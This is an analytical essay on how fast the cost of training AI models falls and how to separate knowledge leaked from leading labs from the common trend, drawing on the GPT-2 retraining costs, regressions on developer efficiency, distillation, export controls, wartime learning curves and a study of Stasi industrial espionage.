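Some people use the price of running a model as further evidence of how fast costs fall. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares three figures: Epoch AI's halving time of about 8 months, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's guess of a 4-fold improvement a year, and the 3-fold improvement a year that Gundlach and colleagues found in *The Price of Progress*. The last figure measures the price of running a model, not the cost of training one, though it is close to the other two.

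Gundlach and colleagues took archived price lists from April 2024 to November 2025 and multiplied each model's lowest prices by the amount of text it processed and produced in a benchmark. Among models that offered the best value when they appeared, the price of reaching a fixed score fell by a factor of 5.3 a year in science and 11.7 in mathematics. For models with downloadable weights, the factors were 4.6 in science, as mentioned earlier, and 4.7 in mathematics. Anyone can host these models, so competition should keep their prices close to the cost of running them. Gundlach and colleagues attribute the extra fall among the other models to shrinking profit margins. Dividing the 4.7 for mathematics by the fall in hardware costs leaves a little over 3, as it did for science.

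The rate of decline varies very widely around the average. On the science test, the price fell by a factor of 31 a year for scores in the highest band and 1.7 for scores in the lowest, before any adjustment for hardware or competition. Once we allow for cheaper chips, algorithms can explain little of the decline in the lowest band. If training costs had a similar pattern, they would fall much faster for a follower just behind the frontier than the average suggests.

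However, we can't assume that they do. The price of using a downloadable model doesn't include the cost of training it. A company that hosts one pays for chips and electricity, and would charge the same whether the training had cost $1 million or $1 billion. Developers can also spend more on training to make a model cheaper to run, by training a smaller model for longer or by building a large one first and distilling it, so that prices fall while training costs rise.

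Tadepalli's pooled estimate, a factor of 2.5 a year, also doesn't measure what a follower pays to train a model. It relies mainly on the price trend from Gundlach and colleagues, which is a sensible choice because Tadepalli wants to know how cheaply AI systems can do research work once they exist.

### Retraining GPT-2

We have actual training costs for GPT-2-level performance from two runs seven years apart. In 2019, OpenAI trained the largest version of GPT-2 on 32 of Google's TPU v3 devices for 168 hours, which cost about $43,000 at $8 per device-hour. *Beating GPT-2 for &lt;&lt;$100* (Karpathy, 2026) describes beating that model's average score on 22 benchmarks with eight H100 chips in about three hours, for $73. The cost fell almost 600-fold, or by a factor of 2.5 a year.

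OpenAI had published GPT-2's design, and Karpathy's version consists of public code, public data and published methods, many of them from an open competition to train small models quickly. No one had to steal secrets or train on a leader's private model to get the 600-fold saving, though there was leakage in the broadest sense, since Karpathy could read OpenAI's paper.

Karpathy credits hardware, software, algorithms and data without saying how much each contributed, but the figures allow a rough split. The price of an hour on one device fell from $8 to $3, a factor of 2.7. The number of device-hours fell from 5,376 to about 24, a factor of 220, partly because the newer chips are faster. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026), uses peak speeds of 420 trillion operations a second for the TPU and 1,979 trillion for the H100, which is 4.7 times as fast. Cheaper, faster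 hardware then accounts for a factor of 13 and everything else for 47. However, for the 16-bit numbers common in training, the H100 figure assumes a mode that skips zeros, which ordinary training doesn't use. Without that mode the H100 is half as fast, and the split becomes 6 for hardware and 94 for everything else. Per year, hardware contributes a factor of 1.3 to 1.4 and everything else 1.7 to 1.9.

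For 2019 to 2024, Gundlach divides "the rest" further. Karpathy had already retrained GPT-2 in 2024 for $672. Gundlach attributes a factor of about 10 to hardware and about 3 to using fewer operations, mainly because Karpathy used better data and OpenAI had trained on the same text many times. Some of the saving from fewer operations therefore came from waste in OpenAI's first attempt. Gundlach attributes the remaining factor of about 2.25 to software that keeps the chips busier and similar gains.

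This leftover matters for measuring leakage. Neither a chip's peak performance per dollar nor a count of training operations includes it, so if we multiply only those two rates, we wrongly count a saving available to every later entrant as imitation advantage. The size of this error is unclear. The prices and the estimate of GPT-2's compute could each be wrong by a factor of several, and such gains have added only about 10% in total in the open competition since 2024.

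The competition also gives a cleaner measure of improvements in methods, because the chips, the data and the approximate size of the model stay the same. Gundlach finds that the operations needed fell by a factor of 1.6 a year from 2019 to 2026, or roughly 2.2 after allowing for better data. Both are well below the Rosetta Stone estimate of 6. One likely reason is that GPT-2 is tiny by current standards, and some of the most important improvements help large models more. The tests are also basic and need no post-training, so they don't capture the extensive recent work on it.

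### The rates compared

For a follower one or two years behind the frontier, the most defensible assumption seems to be that improvements in chips cut the cost by a factor of 1.3 to 1.5 a year and improvements in methods cut it by a factor of 3 to 10, though the evidence doesn't rule out values well outside the range for methods. The rates below are not interchangeable, and those for prices and GPT-2 are useful mainly as checks.

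| Source | Factor per year | What it measures | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, chips | 1.49 | Peak performance per dollar of AI chips sold, 2023–2025 | 1.36 to 1.66 (90% interval) |
| *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* | 2.7 | Pre-training compute for a fixed performance, 2012–2023 | 1.8 to 6.3 (95% interval); 1.5 to 64 with newer data |
| Ho and colleagues, main estimate | 6 | Training compute for a fixed capability, without known distilled models | 1 to 50 across three model families |
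| Ho and colleagues, distilled models included | 5 | The same, with distilled models | Similar; not clearly different from 6 |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10 | All training compute, including post-training | 2 to 50 (80% interval) |
| MIRI | 60 | Compute of the cheapest models at each capability level | Depends on subjective weights; probably includes leakage |
| Gundlach and colleagues, adjusted | 3.2 | Price of running downloadable models at a fixed science score, after removing hardware | 1.5 to 6.8 (90% interval) |
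| Gundlach and colleagues, by score | 1.7 to 31 | Price of running models, lowest and highest score bands, unadjusted | Includes hardware and competition |
| Tadepalli | 2.5 | Mainly the computing needed to run models at a fixed performance | 1.5 to 7.5 |
| Karpathy | 2.5 | Whole cost of training a GPT-2-class model, 2019–2026 | Two data points at rental prices |
| Gundlach | 1.6 | Operations to train a small model on fixed data, 2019–2026 | About 2.2 with better data; may not apply to large models |

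## Can every later entrant collect those gains?

The slowest rate in the table above, 1.6 a year, comes from very small models, while the estimates of 6 and 10 come mostly from much larger ones. The rate may depend on model size, so an isolated entrant may not get the gain that a single average rate implies.

Some methods also never leave the company that invented them, and some developers can't buy the best chips. In both cases, the measured trend shows costs falling faster than they would for an isolated entrant, so dividing by it understates the imitation advantage. Methods that did spread also complicate the calculation, because the leader invented some of them.

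### Gains that need a large training run

According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, the study of 231 models discussed earlier implies that training methods became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. The paper looked for the changes that produced this gain by undoing a small modern language model's improvements one at a time.

Few of the changes more than doubled efficiency. Together, the changes made the modern design 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM, a common type of language model before Google introduced the transformer in 2017. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7, which is too high because the improvements partly overlap. Including published estimates for better data and a few other changes brings the total to about 76, far below 22,000.

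The missing gain seems to come from scale. The researchers trained both designs at a range of sizes and measured how far each model's prediction error exceeded the lowest achievable level. This excess falls as *C*<sup>−0.093</sup> for the transformer and *C*<sup>−0.067</sup> for the LSTM, where *C* is training compute. To match a transformer trained with *C*, an LSTM therefore needs compute proportional to *C*<sup>1.39</sup>, since 0.093 ÷ 0.067 is 1.39. The transformer's advantage grows as *C*<sup>0.39</sup>, or about 2.4 times for each tenfold increase in *C*.

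For a large 2023 training run of about 10<sup>22</sup> operations, the researchers estimate that switching from the LSTM to an early transformer cuts the compute needed by a factor of 352. A better rule for dividing compute between a bigger model and more training data, which DeepMind published in 2022, cuts it by another factor of 3.7, and all other changes together cut it by 2.6. The total is about 3,360. The first two changes, whose benefits depend on scale, account for 88% of that total on a logarithmic scale. For a run of 10<sup>16</sup> operations, the total could be only about 20, less than the factor of 32 that the researchers expect from better chips over ten years.

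This matters for followers because leaders' training runs have kept growing. Suppose developers invent nothing new and train the same kind of transformer with more compute every year. Their methods would seem to improve by 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, but not at all when measured against an ordinary transformer. An isolated entrant trying to match last year's transformer gets none of that 63%, because the model it has to match already used the same design.

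At the small end, a 20-fold gain over 11 years is a factor of only 1.3 a year. Using that rate instead of 3 in the worked example raises the imitation advantage from 2.6 to 5.9. This is an extreme case, since a $10 million run is far larger than 10<sup>16</sup> operations. A follower close behind the frontier has to match a large run, so it gets most of the gain from methods that work best at that size. The correction matters more for small, cheap models, and it may also help explain why published rates of progress differ by an order of magnitude, as Tadepalli notes.

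The size of the effect is doubtful. The largest model in the experiments had 29 million weights, so the figure for 2023 is an extrapolation over about five powers of ten in compute. If the gap between the two exponents were up to 25% larger or smaller, the total gain could be anywhere from 485 to 35,860. The earlier study, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), also looked for changes in the exponents and found so little effect that its main estimate leaves them out. Mertens and colleagues found no statistically significant change between 2022 and 2025 either, but their data begin after both important changes, so this result may show only that nothing comparable has happened since.

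*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* accepts that past gains favoured large runs but offers another possible explanation, which is that researchers developed methods suited to large runs because they were scaling up. If so, developers short of compute might find different methods. Epoch AI thinks that scarcity does push them to be efficient, and it admires two of DeepSeek's inventions: MLA, which reduces the memory a model needs while running, and GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning. It still doubts that such developers innovate faster overall, because testing whether a method works at scale takes a lot of compute.

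### Methods that stay inside one company

Even at the right scale, an average rate mixes methods that everyone has with methods that only some developers have. Mertens and colleagues tried to separate the two, using their 809 language models, which developers released between October 2022 and March 2025. They took each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, and fitted this equation:

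log-odds of score = constant + 0.79 × log<sub>10</sub>(training compute) + date effect + developer effect + remainder

The log-odds of a score *y* are ln(*y* ÷ (1 − *y*)). The date effect is the gain that all developers shared in a given period. The developer effect is what one company's models have in common beyond that, and the remainder is specific to each model.

Dividing an effect by 0.79 converts it into powers of ten of compute. The date effect for the last period, from mid-2024 to early 2025, is 0.69, equivalent to 7.5 times as much compute. A developer in late 2024 therefore needed 7.5 times less compute than a similar one in early 2023 to get the same score. The date effect is more useful for estimating the common cost decline than a trend through the best or cheapest models, because it is meant to exclude what only some companies knew.

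We can convert the developer effects the same way. The ranges below are based on the published standard errors and ignore the uncertainty in the 0.79, so they are somewhat too narrow.

| Developer | Compute efficiency relative to small developers | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 61 | 41 to 92 |
| Microsoft | 60 | 37 to 99 |
| 01.AI | 23 | 9 to 56 |
| xAI | 13 | 0.2 to 950 |
| OpenAI | 10 | 0.2 to 550 |
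| Anthropic | 9 | 0.2 to 380 |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | 7 | 2 to 22 |
| Google | 6 | 2 to 19 |
| Meta | 5 | 1 to 23 |
| DeepSeek | 2.3 | 0.6 to 8 |

The differences between developers are large, but the ranges for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, the companies whose secrets matter most, are so wide that they are almost useless. These companies rarely disclose the size of their models or training data, so Mertens and colleagues had to use an outsider's estimates. DeepSeek comes last, which is striking because people often cite it as a model of efficiency.

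The date effect was already 0.70 in the middle period, from late 2023 to mid-2024, and didn't rise afterwards, so the shared gain isn't a steady yearly rate. The gain also depends on the sample. Among the 122 models from major developers, it is only a factor of 2.2, which is statistically indistinguishable from no progress.

One possible reason is that many of the 809 models are modified versions of other developers' models. On the public leaderboard that supplied most of the data, 770 models derive from 211 base models. When a small developer switches to a newer base model, the regression counts the improvement as shared progress, even though it came from whoever trained the base model.

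The results also vary by subject. On a mathematics test, the shared gain was 11-fold instead of 7.5-fold, and the spread between efficient and inefficient models was 186-fold instead of 41-fold. Some developers may have worked especially hard on mathematics.

At the frontier, Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of performance to compute, so secret methods seem to matter less there. They matter more for reaching a modest score cheaply. In January 2023, Google's Flan UL2 scored 16.6%, after an adjustment for guessing, with 10<sup>23.1</sup> operations. Nvidia's Minitron 4B later scored 18.0% with 10<sup>21.4</sup>, or 50 times fewer. Shared progress and company technology contributed about equally to this. Converted into compute, shared progress accounts for a factor of 7.5 and Nvidia's edge over Google for a factor of about 10. (Their product is more than 50 mainly because Minitron's score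 is slightly higher.)

Treating the whole 50-fold fall as the common cost decline would understate the imitation advantage by a factor of nearly 7. But the company-specific part isn't necessarily leakage, because a follower can invent better methods of its own. Dividing its raw saving by the shared trend then leaves a number that reflects its skill as well as anything it learned from the leader.

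### Teacher models counted as company technology

Because Mertens and colleagues count teacher models as company technology, a company that trains on a stronger model's outputs can look as if it has unusually good methods. Nvidia and Microsoft have by far the largest developer effects, and both have used teacher models.

*Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation* (Muralidharan, Sreenivas and colleagues, 2024) describes how Nvidia made Minitron 4B. Nvidia started with its existing Nemotron-4 15B model, which has 15.6 billion weights, and removed the least important parts. It then trained what was left to imitate the original model's output probabilities, using 94 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

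A common approximation for training compute is 6 × weights × tokens. For Minitron, with 4.2 billion weights, this gives 2.4 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations, which is the 10<sup>21.4</sup> that Mertens and colleagues use. Their figure therefore leaves out the compute used to train Minitron's teacher, Nemotron-4. Nemotron-4 had trained on 8 trillion tokens, so the same formula gives 7.5 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations, about 300 times as many as for Minitron. If we count the teacher, compute rose sixfold from Flan UL2 to Minitron instead of falling 50-fold.

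That comparison is a bit unfair to Nvidia, which also got a much better 15B model. In a fairer comparison by Muralidharan and colleagues, each additional model needed up to 40 times fewer training tokens than a model trained from scratch, but the compute needed for the whole family of three fell by a factor of only 1.8.

None of this is leakage, because the teacher model was Nvidia's own. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that companies often train a large internal model to make their other models stronger.

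By contrast, Microsoft's earlier Phi models largely distil OpenAI's GPT-4, according to Abdin, Eldan and colleagues (2024) in *Phi-4 Technical Report*. Phi-4 was trained mostly on synthetic data, with OpenAI's GPT-4o as its teacher. This counts as leakage even if OpenAI agreed to it, but the regression would credit the result to Microsoft.

Still, Microsoft's own work probably explains part of its advantage. Phi-4 beat its teacher, GPT-4o, on graduate-level science questions (56% against 51%) and competition mathematics (80% against 75%), which is hard to explain by imitation alone. Abdin and colleagues credit their methods for generating data and for post-training. Phi-4 also nearly matched GPT-4o on MMLU-Pro (70% against 73%), but it did far worse on a test of factual recall (3% against 39%), so a different benchmark might have given Microsoft a much smaller developer effect.

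Rerunning the regression without distilled models, or with the teacher models' compute included, would show how much of these developer effects remains. Until that is done, the effects are a poor measure of how much followers can achieve on their own.

### Chips at a different price

How much the isolated entrant would pay also depends on the price this particular follower faces for computing. For a Chinese developer under US export controls, that price can differ substantially from the world average.

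On paper, the difference in performance per dollar between Chinese and American chips may be small. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) compares two chips from 2022, Huawei's Ascend 910B and Nvidia's H100. The Huawei chip had a little over a third of the peak speed (376 trillion operations a second against 989 trillion) and cost a little over a third as much ($16,000 against $44,000), so peak performance per dollar was about the same.

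In practice, Chinese developers have strongly preferred Nvidia's chips. Of 130 notable Chinese language models from 2017 to 2024, developers trained more than 90% on Western hardware. Blablová and Rahman, writing in mid-2025, give several reasons:

- Huawei reportedly made only 200,000 of its 910B chips in 2024, when about a million Nvidia chips reached China legally.
- Fewer than half of the chips from Huawei's manufacturer, SMIC, reportedly work, compared with 90% at Taiwan's TSMC.
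- The 910B moves data more slowly than the H100, which matters a great deal when thousands of chips train one model together.
- Developers often complain that Huawei's software is unstable and badly documented.

The Nvidia chips that China could buy legally were mostly weaker versions too. One of them, the H800, has the same peak speed as the H100 but slower memory and slower connections to other chips. Denain and Wu therefore assume that Chinese training runs use a smaller share of the chips' peak speed. An estimate based on peak performance per dollar doesn't account for this.

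Suppose, for illustration, that these problems together make each useful operation 1.5 times as expensive for the follower. In the worked example, the common cost decline is then 2.6 instead of 3.9, and the imitation advantage is 3.8 instead of 2.6. A follower that rents good chips abroad, or buys smuggled ones, needs a smaller correction or none, so the correction depends on which chips it actually used. Where chips are scarce, cost may not be the main constraint, because a developer may be unable to buy enough of them at any reasonable price.

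### How much of the shared trend came from the leader?

A date effect shows that developers improved at about the same time, but not whether they all had the same idea independently or one had it and the others copied it.

Copying can be fast. The academic team that nearly matched AlphaFold 2 within seven months may also have used less compute. Epoch AI estimates 1.4 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations for the team's less accurate model and 3 × 10<sup>21</sup> for AlphaFold 2. Some of the reasoning models that followed o1 within months used several times less training compute than o1 did. Epoch AI has also heard by word of mouth that Anthropic needed only about two weeks to reproduce the idea behind o1.

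Mertens and colleagues divide their data into periods of nine months to a year. If a method spreads across the industry within one of these periods, the regression counts nearly all of its benefit as shared progress. They excluded reasoning models, but any other method that spreads as quickly causes the same problem.

Many of the most important methods came from leaders. Google introduced the transformer, its subsidiary DeepMind published the better rule for dividing compute, and OpenAI built the first reasoning model. If an isolated entrant had neither the transformer nor DeepMind's rule, and nobody else would have found them, only a factor of 2.6 would remain of the 3,360-fold gain between 2012 and 2023. This estimate is much too pessimistic, since somebody else probably would have found them eventually, but it shows how little of the trend might be independent of the leading companies.

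This correction applies if an "isolated" entrant is one whose leader keeps everything secret, but not if it is one that lacks only the leader's outputs.

Copying also costs money. MiniMax and Z.ai still use most of their development compute for work other than final training runs, so Epoch AI concludes that learning from leaders didn't remove the need for experiments. Even a follower that understood a new method on the day of its release would need perhaps three months to train a model with it, and the leader would keep improving in the meantime. Epoch AI also cites an economic study in which a 10% rise in research spending by firms with similar technology raised a company's own market value by 2–3%. That benefit doesn't look large enough to make up for having a tenth of the leader's compute.

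The spending shares are good evidence that followers still have to search for methods that work. They are weaker evidence that copying saves little, because we don't know how many more experiments these companies would have needed without the leaders' example. The shares also measure dollars, not operations. Denain and Wu point out that experiments keep chips less busy than final runs do, so experiments probably account for a smaller share of the computing than of the spending.

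Also, Epoch AI addresses whether followers can compete at the frontier with a tenth of the compute, not how much less they pay for last year's capability.

### Knowledge that flows the other way

Chinese developers' methods and models now also help American companies. In March 2026, the American company Cursor released Composer 2, a coding model built from the weights of Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese developer Moonshot. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that the company chose Kimi after comparing several base models, then trained it further on code. Cursor adapted DeepSeek's GRPO algorithm for the reinforcement learning that followed.

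eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) quotes a Cursor executive's estimate that about a quarter of the compute behind the final model came from the base. If Cursor could have trained an equally good base with the same compute, Moonshot's weights reduced its compute by a factor of 4 ÷ 3, or 1.3. The real saving was probably larger, because this calculation leaves out the experiments that Moonshot needed to develop Kimi.

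Other companies have done the same. *Harvey's Kimi K3 move signals growing traction among US businesses* (Chen, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that the American legal AI company Harvey built its first in-house model on Moonshot's newer Kimi K3. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) cites recent launches like these as evidence that American and Chinese developers borrow from each other.

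It can be hard to establish who borrowed from whom. *Cheaper, open and intelligent* (Chan and O'Brien, 2026) reports that the US government accused Moonshot of using covert, though not necessarily illegal, methods to build K3 from Anthropic's model Fable. China's government rejects such claims as groundless. If the accusation is right, Harvey's model indirectly contains some of Anthropic's work, which went to China and came back to the US through K3.

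Cursor and Harvey aren't leaders in the sense used here, so their cases show only that followers' work helps other American companies. Chan and O'Brien also mention firms such as Coinbase that are switching to Chinese models to save money, but a company doesn't learn how to build a model by being a customer. There is less evidence about the leaders themselves, though Epoch AI mentions an unconfirmed suggestion that Anthropic has trained on data from DeepSeek's models.

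Methods that followers invent and publish belong in the common cost decline, because an entrant cut off from the leader could still use them. Crediting the leader with the whole shared trend would therefore overstate leakage. The leader's own borrowing from others lowers the original cost of its model and so reduces the raw saving.

### Which way each correction moves the estimate

| What is wrong with using the measured trend | Corrected common cost decline | Estimated leakage |
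|---|---|---|
| The trend comes from large runs, but the capability needs only a small one | Smaller | Goes up |
| The trend includes methods that only some companies have | Smaller | Goes up |
| The trend leaves out the compute used to train teachers | Smaller | Goes up |
| The follower pays more than average for each useful operation | Smaller | Goes up |
| The trend includes methods that the leader published or that its staff took elsewhere | Smaller | Goes up, if leakage includes papers and staff |
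| The trend includes methods that followers invented | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| The follower has unusually good methods of its own | Larger | Goes down |

Most of these corrections raise the estimate of leakage, but we can't simply multiply them together, because they overlap. The transformer, for instance, works best at scale and also came from a leader, so an analyst who removed its benefit for both reasons would count it twice.

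The correction for a follower's own methods goes in the opposite direction from the others, and it could be as large as all of them. The 41-fold spread between models is larger than the entire tenfold saving in the worked example. Even with a better estimate of the trend, we couldn't tell whether a follower with unusually low costs had learned from the leader or had simply done good work.

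## Which research designs can tell leakage from a common trend?

With enough followers, a regression on developers' costs over several years should average out differences in skill and luck, but it may not tell leakage from a common trend. A regression finds the mix of suspected causes that best fits the data. The leader's stock of knowledge grows while chips get cheaper and public methods improve, so if followers' costs fall over the same years, each of these changes could explain the fall about as well as the others.

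### How a trend can pass for learning

Economists know this problem from the learning curve, the observation that a product's cost tends to fall by a fixed percentage each time the total number ever made doubles. Nordhaus (2014), in *The Perils of the Learning Model for Modeling Endogenous Technological Change*, criticised the usual way of estimating it. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, restate Nordhaus's model, in which the cost of one unit is

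*c* = *c*<sub>0</sub> × *Z*<sup>−*b*</sup> × *e*<sup>−*at*</sup>

Here *Z* is experience, meaning the total number made so far, *b* is the strength of learning, and *a* is the yearly rate at which costs would fall anyway. If output has been growing steadily at a rate *g*, experience grows at that rate too, and costs fall by *a* + *b* × *g* a year. A researcher who leaves out the trend attributes the whole fall to experience:

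estimated learning = (*a* + *b* × *g*) ÷ *g* = *b* + *a* ÷ *g*

Suppose the true *b* is 0.10, so that doubling experience cuts costs by about 7%. If the outside trend is 5% a year and output grows by 20% a year, costs fall by 0.05 + 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.07, or 7% a year. Dividing by 0.20 gives an estimate of 0.35, three and a half times the true value. A government that used this estimate to justify a subsidy would expect doubling experience to cut costs by 22% instead of about 7%.

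More data of the same kind wouldn't reduce the error, because it comes from the formula, not from noise. The error is also larger for products whose output grows slowly. At 10% growth a year, the estimate would be 0.60.

To apply this to AI, let *Z* be the leader's stock of knowledge and *b* the effect of leakage on followers' costs. Suppose the leader's knowledge doubles every year, costs fall by a factor of 3.9 a year for everyone, and nothing leaks. The regression would still show followers' costs falling by a factor of 3.9 with each doubling of the leader's knowledge, and we would mistake the entire common decline for leakage.

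Causation can also run backwards. Cheaper products sell more, so falling costs increase experience. Similarly, a leader that sees its followers' costs falling may spend more on research to stay ahead, so their falling costs increase its knowledge.

Adding a time trend to the regression often fails to solve the problem because a stock, such as cumulative production, changes smoothly. In one wartime series that Lafond and colleagues examined, the monthly growth of aircraft production fluctuated by about 4.7 percentage points, while the growth of cumulative production fluctuated by only 0.6. When experience rises almost in a straight line on a logarithmic scale, it is nearly indistinguishable from a time trend. The estimates then have huge margins of error, and small changes to the data can flip their signs. The leader's knowledge also accumulates, so it probably poses the same problem.

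Existing estimates for AI don't solve this problem. Ho and colleagues separate better methods from extra compute, but they don't separate leaked methods from those a developer came up with itself. The regression by Mertens and colleagues has no term for leakage, so its date, developer and model effects absorb the benefit of leaked methods.

The economist Charles Manski described a related difficulty, the reflection problem, in 1993. Someone who sees a person and a mirror image move together can't tell from the movements alone which one causes the other. Similarly, members of a group who behave alike may be influencing one another or responding to the same outside causes. Suppose the average efficiency of AI developers triples in a year. Common causes may have produced the whole increase, or they may have raised efficiency by a factor of only about 1.7, with each developer gaining another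 factor of 1.7 by copying the rest. The average is the same either way, so we need information about who could copy from whom to tell the two cases apart.

### Weapons factories in wartime

To separate experience from the trend, researchers need cases where output changes abruptly for reasons unrelated to cost. Lafond and colleagues found such cases in American military production during the Second World War. The armed forces ordered what the fighting required, with little regard for price, and orders surged, levelled off and then fell. Ford began making its M-20 armoured car in May 1943 and was producing 400 a month by September. By the following spring it had cut production sharply, yet the labour needed for each car kept falling.

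Lafond and colleagues assembled three datasets, partly from Ford's archives and a formerly classified handbook. In each, they related changes in cost to changes in experience and allowed for a constant monthly trend.

| Data | Fall in cost when experience doubles | Trend per month | Trend's share of the total fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour hours for 152 aircraft, ships and vehicles, or plants making them | 14% | 2.2% | 33% |
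| Unit costs of 523 military products, early and late in the war | 4% | 0.4% | 60% |
| Contract prices for 7 branches of the army | 7% | 0.4% | 54% |

They conclude that experience and the trend contributed about equally. The published version, *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022), reports much the same result.

Their results also allow a rough check of Nordhaus's formula. For the 523 products, Lafond and colleagues estimated *b* at 0.055 with the trend included. Experience grew by 7.4% a month, so the formula predicts an estimate of about 0.11 without the trend. They got 0.098. For the labour data, leaving out the trend raised the estimate much less, from 0.22 to 0.25. Experience grew very unevenly there, and the formula assumes steady growth.

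There are some good reasons to doubt the exact shares:

- Lafond and colleagues had no monthly figures for research spending on each product. Research grew during the war and may have lowered costs, so the estimates may credit some of its effect to experience and some to the trend.
- They had to guess how much experience manufacturers had before the war. Other plausible guesses could raise the trend's share to about 70%.
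- The contract-price result is fragile. If each branch can have its own trend, the effect of experience disappears, though the margin of error is wide.
- Firms that cut costs quickly could hope for more orders, so demand wasn't completely independent of cost.

The trend may also include some learning from other firms. Lafond and colleagues tested for this by adding total war production to the regression and found no consistent effect. But even with an enormous and largely accidental shock, they couldn't say which mechanisms caused either half of the decline. A similar study of AI might show that followers' costs fall when the leader's knowledge jumps, but not whether papers, model outputs or former staff were responsible.

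### East German spies

The East German case is closer to the problem of leakage, because the secret police, the Stasi, recorded the flow of secrets. Western countries restricted exports of advanced technology to the communist bloc, and the Stasi responded by running informants in Western companies. *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2017) uses the Stasi's database of 189,725 pieces of scientific and technical information from almost 3,000 informants.

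Each entry has a date, a source and keywords, and Glitz and Meyersson used the keywords to assign entries to 16 industrial sectors. They then compared the information a sector received over three years, relative to its output, with the change in its productivity gap over the next three. The gap is the difference between West and East German total factor productivity, which is output relative to the labour and capital used.

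The regression includes year effects, which remove any trend common to all sectors, and sector effects, which remove each sector's usual rate of progress relative to the West. It also controls for patents and the initial gap. It therefore tests only whether a sector that received unusually many secrets at a particular time then progressed unusually fast relative to the West.

An increase of one standard deviation in information reduced the logarithm of the productivity gap by 0.069, or roughly 7%. ITIF (2022), an American think tank, reports that the figure in the published paper is 7.3 percentage points.

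Bias could have produced this result or hidden part of it. When West German firms invented more, the Stasi had more to steal, but the West also pulled further ahead, which would make spying look less useful than it was. The Stasi might also have sent spies into industries that planners already expected to improve, which would make spying look more useful than it was.

Glitz and Meyersson dealt with this by looking for changes in the flow of secrets that didn't result from the Stasi's choices. In one test, they used only the variation they could predict from informants already in place in 1970. In another, they used the disappearance of productive informants, who might have retired, lost their jobs or been at risk of discovery. The first test's estimate was about a third larger than the original and the second's was 2.5 times as large, though neither difference was statistically significant.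 A weakness of the second test is that West German counterintelligence may have worked hardest in the industries that were advancing fastest.

They also checked whether the stolen information appeared to help countries that never received it. Across 18 other developed countries, the combined effect on productivity relative to West Germany was small and statistically insignificant. Within Germany, the effect came from faster growth in the East, not slower growth in the West. These checks make it fairly hard to dismiss the finding as a common trend.

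The total benefit is much less certain. In the 2017 version, West German productivity was 2.9 times East German productivity in 1989 and would have been about 3.1 times as high without espionage, so East Germany's productivity relative to the West would have been about 6% lower. In the published version, Glitz and Meyersson (2020) put this reduction at 13.3%, more than twice as large, although the estimated effect of a given amount of information barely changed. Estimating the total requires simulating two decades without spying, and the result depends on how quickly a sector that has fallen behind recovers by other means. In the 2017 simulation, such a sector recovers about half of any loss within three years.

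For electronics, the Stasi's main target, the 2017 estimate is much larger. The West's productivity was 5.2 times the East's and would have been 6.6 times without spying, so espionage made the East's electronics industry about 28% more productive, though it still fell further behind the West over the period.

Three of their other findings matter for AI:

- A few items seem to have accounted for most of the benefit. The Stasi rated only 2.8% of assessed items "very valuable", and these had by far the largest effect per item. The pattern isn't tidy, though, because items of low value also seemed to help more than average ones.
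- Secrets helped most in sectors that were already close to the West German level, presumably because engineers there could make use of them.
- Spying reduced East Germany's own patenting. Without it, East Germany would probably have done more research, which in the simulation makes up for about a quarter of the loss.

Because of the last finding, we can't model an isolated entrant just by removing the leaked knowledge and holding everything else fixed. A developer that can't copy will spend more on its own experiments.

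Year effects make the study more convincing by removing trends common to all 16 sectors, but they would also remove the benefit of a stolen management technique that helped every sector equally. The totals therefore cover only benefits that differed between sectors. *The benefits of industrial espionage*, a summary from the Barcelona School of Economics, adds that East Germany had a planned economy and faced a trade embargo, and that spying has changed a great deal since. The size of the effect probably doesn't carry over to AI companies, though the same research design might work for studying them.

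### Rebuilding the leader's old model

One way to estimate the common cost decline is to ask a leader that spent $100 million on a model to match that model's capability a year later, as cheaply as possible, using current chips and methods. The new cost would reflect cheaper hardware, public progress and the leader's own secrets. An isolated entrant would lack those secrets, so it should normally have to pay at least as much.

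Suppose the leader could now reach the same capability for $15 million, and the follower paid $10 million. The isolated entrant would pay at least $15 million, so the imitation advantage is at least 1.5. If the leader's cost were $8 million, the bound would be 0.8, which is uninformative because we already expect the advantage to be at least 1.

This requires the leader's detailed cost records and a fixed set of tests to define what counts as matching the old model. Both cost figures should cover only final training runs, because the leader doesn't have to repeat its original search for methods that work.

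The bound fails if the leader makes little effort to control the cost of the second attempt, which is quite likely when it has better uses for its engineers. If the leader trains the replacement on outputs from its own newer models, the bound still holds but is weaker, because an isolated entrant wouldn't have those outputs.

Leaders have done something like this commercially. On Ho and colleagues' scale, OpenAI's small GPT-4o-mini scores 1.66, slightly above the original GPT-4 at 1.60. But OpenAI hasn't published what either model cost to train, and may have distilled the small one from a larger model. Karpathy's retraining of GPT-2 does have published costs, but OpenAI didn't carry it out, and GPT-2 is far from the current frontier. No leader seems to have published a proper rerun of a recent model.

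### Crossing recipes with chips

Researchers could train models to the same capability with an old and a new training recipe (the model's design, data and training methods), each on old and new chips. Comparing the four costs would show how much of the common decline comes from hardware, how much from recipes, and whether the two reinforce each other.

In the worked example, better chips alone would cut a $100 million cost to $77 million, and better methods alone would cut it to $33 million. If the two are independent, both together should cut it to $25.6 million. But a new recipe may depend on features that only new chips have, such as fast low-precision arithmetic. If the new recipe on new chips costs $20 million, the combination cuts the cost by a further factor of 1.28. Multiplying the separate rates would miss that factor and overstate the imitation advantage.

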